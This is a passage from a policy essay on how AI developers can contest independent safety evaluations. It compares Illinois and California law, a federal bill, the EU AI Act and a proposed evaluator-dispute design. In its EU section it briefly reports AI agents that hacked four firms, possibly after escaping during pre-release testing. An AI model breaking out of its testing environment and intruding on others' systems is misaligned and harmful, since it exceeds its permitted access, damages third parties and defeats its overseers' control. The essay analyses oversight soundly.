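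Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the evidence it could not publish makes a stronger case. That may be right, but METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Publishing it probably would not settle the matter.

Anthropic's agreement gives METR's conclusions some support, because the company has seen all the evidence. That support would be stronger if the conclusions were plainly against the company's interests. They invite regulation, but potential investors can also read in them that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI.

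By disclosing the redactions, METR at least let readers know how incomplete the public evidence is. Its earlier study of four AI companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), stated that, except where noted, nothing else the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore judge that report largely on its published contents, but they know from the November statement that they cannot do so here.

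Anthropic said it made the November cuts to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is commercial, but it is also about safety if faster progress is itself dangerous, so it does not alone show which interest the company was protecting. In 2025 METR had judged for itself whether Anthropic's cuts were justified, but in the statement that opens the November assessment, METR quotes the company's reason without endorsing it.

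One remedy is to show the missing evidence to someone other than a competitor. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. White replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted version, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne answered the same day that a commercial reason for not publishing something is no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

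Byrne's argument is good because a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models and has a public duty to examine the risks. A leak is possible, and the committee would probably need expert help to check METR's analysis. But even a limited check by people Anthropic had not chosen would give the public a reason, independent of METR and the company, to trust the conclusions. Mowshowitz would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the full report, which would not require Anthropic's consent.

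## Laws and proposals for contesting a verdict on an AI system

METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it could not make the company act on it. Laws that legislatures passed or considered in 2026 attach consequences to some findings. A developer that disputes such a finding needs to know who will hear its objection and what it must do in the meantime.

### California and Illinois

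California's law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, doesn't require developers to hire one. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no procedure for contesting a finding. Developers have little need for such a procedure, because an adverse finding doesn't oblige them to do anything.

By 2028 a state agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports or conduct that casts doubt on its competence. A developer could presumably complain to the agency, but punishing the IVO would not withdraw its finding.

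An audit could matter more if someone later sued the developer over harm. Under the law, having had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The law does not mention the audit's result, so courts will have to decide how much an adverse one should count. Connecticut's pilot scheme offers companies a clearer benefit. Kalkar and colleagues report that a company that passes verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

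Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of Illinois, California and New York, and only Illinois requires an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with these and related duties, describes any material deviations and may recommend improvements. The auditor mainly judges whether the company followed its own rules, and does not have to test any models.

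The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. The Act gives it no right to comment on a draft, get a second opinion or appeal. (The Act does require a state agency to give a company notice and a hearing before fining it $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement.) The company can still dispute the audit publicly. The Act bans materially misleading statements about risk or compliance, but exempts those that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

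The Act does not require the company to follow the auditor's recommendations. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company violates the Act if it fails to comply with its own framework, so an adverse audit could become evidence in such a suit, and the company could argue in court that the auditor was wrong. The Act would not stop the company from selling the model before the court ruled. Even the smallest company covered takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum first penalty is less than 18 hours' revenue. Bad publicity from the audit might well cost the company more than that penalty.

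### The FRONTIER bill in Congress

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Kalkar and colleagues call the FRONTIER AI Act, would go further. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as introduced in July 2026 and pending in a House committee. According to BillTrack50, large developers would have annual audits and very large ones would have "ongoing" assessments by licensed IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues say these assessments would take place every six months.

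The bill would set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, so a violation that lasted 180 days could cost $180 million. That is still a small share of what the biggest developers earn. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the threshold for the "very large" category according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, takes in almost $14 million a day.

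PolicyRisk also describes an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Disobeying could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges. This verdict would come from a government official rather than an IVO. Under the general law on federal agencies, a company can usually ask a court to review a final order. The court may suspend the order while it considers the case, but filing the lawsuit does not itself suspend it. Unless Congress wrote different rules into the bill, a developer would normally have to withdraw the model first and argue afterwards.

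"Imminent catastrophic risk" is a demanding standard. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill from Anthropic would likewise limit government action to cases where an evaluation finds such a risk, from an attack or loss of control that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Success on 26 of 100 dangerous tasks is far from enough to show that risk. The standard protects developers from mistaken shutdowns, but most disputed findings would never lead to an order.

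Another federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make it harder to contest a finding by suing the evaluator. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without that immunity, a rich company could frighten a small evaluator into silence. But a developer that lost sales because of a careless test would have no claim against the IVO, so it would need a way to get the finding corrected.

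Some developers support outside review. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the plan. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists industry leaders among those calling for independent assessment. However, it is much easier for a developer to endorse a rule that also binds its rivals than to obey an unfavorable verdict under that rule.

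### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a fuller procedure than any of the American laws. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and a case can go through these steps:

1. The AI Office asks for documents. It may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards.
2. If the documents are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale danger from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer must give access, and the Commission must state its reasons for wanting it.
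3. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access or ignores such a request.

The Act calls these measures requests, but the fines make them binding in practice. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover (about 11 days' revenue), whichever is higher.

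A developer can object at several points. Under product-safety rules that the Act borrows, the developer normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the Commission imposes a measure. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The developer could accept binding commitments without conceding that the evaluation was right.

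The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer can challenge a binding measure in the EU courts, but under the EU treaties a lawsuit does not suspend the measure. The developer must ask separately for a suspension and show that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm, and the courts don't normally treat financial loss as irreparable. The developer will therefore usually have to comply before the court rules, like a British builder after adjudication. EU courts tend to check complex technical judgements only for manifest error, so they might uphold a measure without deciding whether the developer's test or the Commission's was better.

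The EU may soon make its first serious use of these powers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December. They would be about AI agents that had hacked four firms, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The companies might be able to contest the Commission's authority without disputing the facts of the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so if the agents escaped during such tests, the companies could argue that the Act did not apply.

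The weaker of two replies is that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that hacks another company's computers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, which poorly describes an agent breaking out by accident. The better reply is that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. That word would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. A court might still hold that these duties begin only once a model is on the market, in which case the Commission would have no say over a dangerous model that a developer kept for its own use.

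### How Kalkar and colleagues would handle a dispute

Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure that deals with many objections before anyone knows the result. All four work at the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have some stake in seeing independent evaluation grow, but the procedure limits evaluators as well as companies.

Before testing, the IVO writes a plan that specifies the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. It must record and justify any later change, and its report must separate planned tests from exploratory ones. This prevents the IVO from trying new tests until one gives an alarming result and then presenting it as the planned test. The developer also has to raise any objections to the methods before it knows whether they will favour it. The paper does not explicitly give the developer a right to comment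 on the plan, but it should.

A company that objects to a request for access to information must propose an alternative. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a final and legally binding decision.

If some evidence is still missing, because it does not exist or the company won't share it, the IVO reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. "Insufficient evidence" is a valid result, so that a company cannot get a pass by withholding information. This deters withholding only if a company needs a favourable finding to release a system. If the rule instead allowed release unless an IVO found danger, a company would gain by withholding the evidence.

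After the final report, the company can correct the problem, dispute the finding or do both. For each serious deficiency, the IVO must describe the evidence that would show the company had fixed it. The IVO then retests the system and checks whether the fix has broken something else.

Kalkar and colleagues would send a technical dispute to a second panel of evaluators that had no part in the first evaluation. A protected reserve would pay the panel, and neither the company nor the original IVO could veto the panel's work. But the panel would give only an "opinion", and they do not say that it binds anyone. If the disagreement continued, it would stay visible in the record.

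The design is therefore strict about access but leaves the finding itself open to dispute. This is sensible while testing methods are immature, because an arbitrator can decide whether an evaluator needs a document more reliably than a panel can decide how dangerous a model is. But it also lets a determined developer go through every step and still reject the result. The paper's proposal gives the company a "defined opportunity" to respond but sets no time limit and does not specify whether the model may stay on sale meanwhile.

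### Evidence, not verdicts

Kalkar and colleagues hold that an IVO's findings are "evidence, not verdicts", and that regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide how to act on them. Illinois already works roughly this way, since the auditor only reports and the Attorney General decides whether to sue.

This principle makes findings easier to accept. A developer can choose not to contest a finding that its model succeeded on 26 of 100 tasks under specified conditions without conceding that it should hold the model back. It may even agree with the finding, since its own score of 14 was measured under different conditions. The principle also keeps evaluators out of decisions about how much risk the public should run.

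But someone still has to decide whether the developer may release the model, and the developer can question that person's authority to decide. A regulator can cite a statute, but it may lack the staff to question the IVO's work and so simply adopt the finding. The finding would then in effect be a verdict, and the developer's only serious technical hearing would have been before a panel whose opinion is not officially binding.

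Insurers and buyers have no public mandate and no duty to hear the developer. This is defensible when there are many of them, since each is only deciding what to do with its own money. But if the law required insurance and only two firms sold it, their refusal would amount to a ban the developer could not appeal.

Another risk is that nobody acts on a finding. In its count, the Belfer Center found little sign that governments had acted on adverse findings. More evidence will not help if the people who receive it have no duty to decide. A legislature could require the regulator to respond to each serious finding by a deadline and give reasons.

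### Who appoints and pays the evaluator

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and in California it would choose and pay an IVO if it hired one. Both laws forbid payment that depends on the result. Illinois also forbids hiring an auditor if either side has a "financial interest" in the other, a term the Act does not define. Under these rules, an auditor can still hope to be hired again the next year.

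The same worry applies to Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, which Kalkar and colleagues cite as an example of evaluation that a company commissions and pays for. Accenture has many other clients, so it may depend less on Anthropic than a small non-profit would. But it is a consulting firm, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not sell advice to the companies they evaluate. They model this rule on a 2002 American law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

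They would replace such contracts with a compulsory fund. Developers would pay fees into it on a sliding scale, and an administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. Companies could challenge an assignment over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. Evaluators would receive no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The idea has a precedent in the United States, where drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their own products since 1992. The Gujarat experiment, which paid pollution auditors from a central fund, gives some reason to expect more honest findings.

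The fund would create a new dependence, because evaluators would need to please its administrator. Kalkar and colleagues propose placing the administrator within the body that licenses IVOs, but under separate governance. If that separation failed, an evaluator that offended one organisation could lose both its licence and its income.

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI testing has few settled standards. An audit standards board could write them, specifying how hard evaluators must try to draw out a model's abilities and how they should report uncertainty. Developers could then dispute the rules while the board was writing them, instead of after an unfavorable verdict. Kalkar and colleagues want one body to write the standards and another to check evaluators' work, much as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reviews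 financial audits. The second body would examine some evaluations at random and others in response to complaints, and could order a new analysis at the evaluator's expense. However, a mistaken standard would cause errors in every evaluation that used it, as would a bad set of shared tasks.

Some proposals would have government audit AI systems. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine systems for auditing high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the potential harm was great, the risks uncertain and the information sensitive. In American aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. They recommend funding this work through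 both taxes and industry fees. Private auditors could do more of the other auditing. The study did not measure whether the audits worked.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders that called for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). The signatories, who included Consumer Reports and Common Cause, argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

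### Political direction and shared beliefs

Public evaluators need protection from politicians as well as from companies. The US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls the centre "tiny" and adds that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public auditor in a jurisdiction as large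 as the United States might need hundreds of employees.

According to Reuters, a White House official mentioned coordination problems, which can be a real reason to reorganise an agency. Elected leaders should also have a say in how much risk the country accepts. But they should not influence the reported number of tasks a model completes, and a developer that lost a close case would now have grounds to suspect that they had. If it won, its rivals could equally suspect favouritism. Publishing the centre's methods and results would let outsiders check for such influence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to insulate the body that licenses IVOs from political changes, perhaps by placing it outside government.

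Critics object to the beliefs of private evaluators and point to their ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has devoted much money to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite an analysis that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of AI companies, and they warn of an ideological "monoculture". These ties could bias verdicts in opposite directions, because an evaluator that fears catastrophe may be too harsh, while one with friends at the company may be too lenient.

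Evaluators can reply that their beliefs don't change how many tasks a model completes. METR has also repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low, which an evaluator determined to raise the alarm would be unlikely to do. Beliefs can still affect which dangers an evaluator looks for and how it reads an unclear result. Writing a plan in advance limits bias in reading results, as does testing the evaluators themselves. Kalkar and colleagues propose sometimes hiding these tests among the evaluators' ordinary work. To widen the range of dangers considered, a licensing body could make sure that evaluators with different backgrounds take part. It would have to judge them by their work, because nobody has a good test for ideological bias, and a developer could otherwise disqualify any critic by calling them an ideologue.

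### The 20% threshold under three sets of rules

Suppose the developer has written the 20% threshold into its published framework. The developer measures a score of 14%, an outside evaluator measures 26%, and the developer releases the model.

| | Illinois law | EU AI Act | Kalkar and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | The Act requires an audit, which may include no new test | The AI Office or its experts | An IVO that the fund assigns |
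| Where the developer can object first | No formal stage before a lawsuit | In dialogue and at a hearing | In a written reply, then before a second panel |
| Who can make it withdraw the model | Nobody, under this Act | The Commission | A regulator or court, under some other law |
| During the dispute | The model can stay on sale, at the risk of a penalty | A measure applies unless a court suspends it | Not specified |

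In Illinois, the auditor would have to decide whether the developer had broken its own rule. The framework might not specify how hard testers should coax the model, and the Act doesn't either, so the auditor could reasonably report a material deviation or accept the 14. If the Attorney General sued, a court would have to interpret the developer's vaguely worded threshold. Meanwhile, the developer could raise the threshold to 40% for future releases, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

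The EU Act contains no 20% threshold for dangerous tasks. The Commission would have to show a serious and substantiated concern, and the developer's framework would be only part of the evidence. At the hearing, the developer could present its figure of 14 and explain why real attackers would be less patient than the evaluator. If the Commission still requested a withdrawal, the developer would have to comply or risk a fine while it challenged the request in court. The Act doesn't specify how much coaxing or what success rate makes a concern serious, so much would depend on the Commission's judgement.

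Under Kalkar and colleagues' design, the plan could set the amount of coaxing before the test, which would remove the main cause of the gap between 14 and 26. The developer could still ask for a second panel. Suppose the panel ran 100 new tasks as planned and the model succeeded on 23. The 95% interval would be about 16–32%, so the panel might fairly report insufficient evidence to tell whether the true rate was above or below 20%. The design has no rule for whether the developer could then release the model, so a legislature would have to set one in advance.

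None of the three sets a deadline for the final decision. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at the leading developers, while a case in the EU courts can easily take more than a year. A developer that withdrew a safe model might have replaced it several times by the time it won. In Illinois, a developer that kept a dangerous model on sale might have stopped selling it before the yearly audit began.
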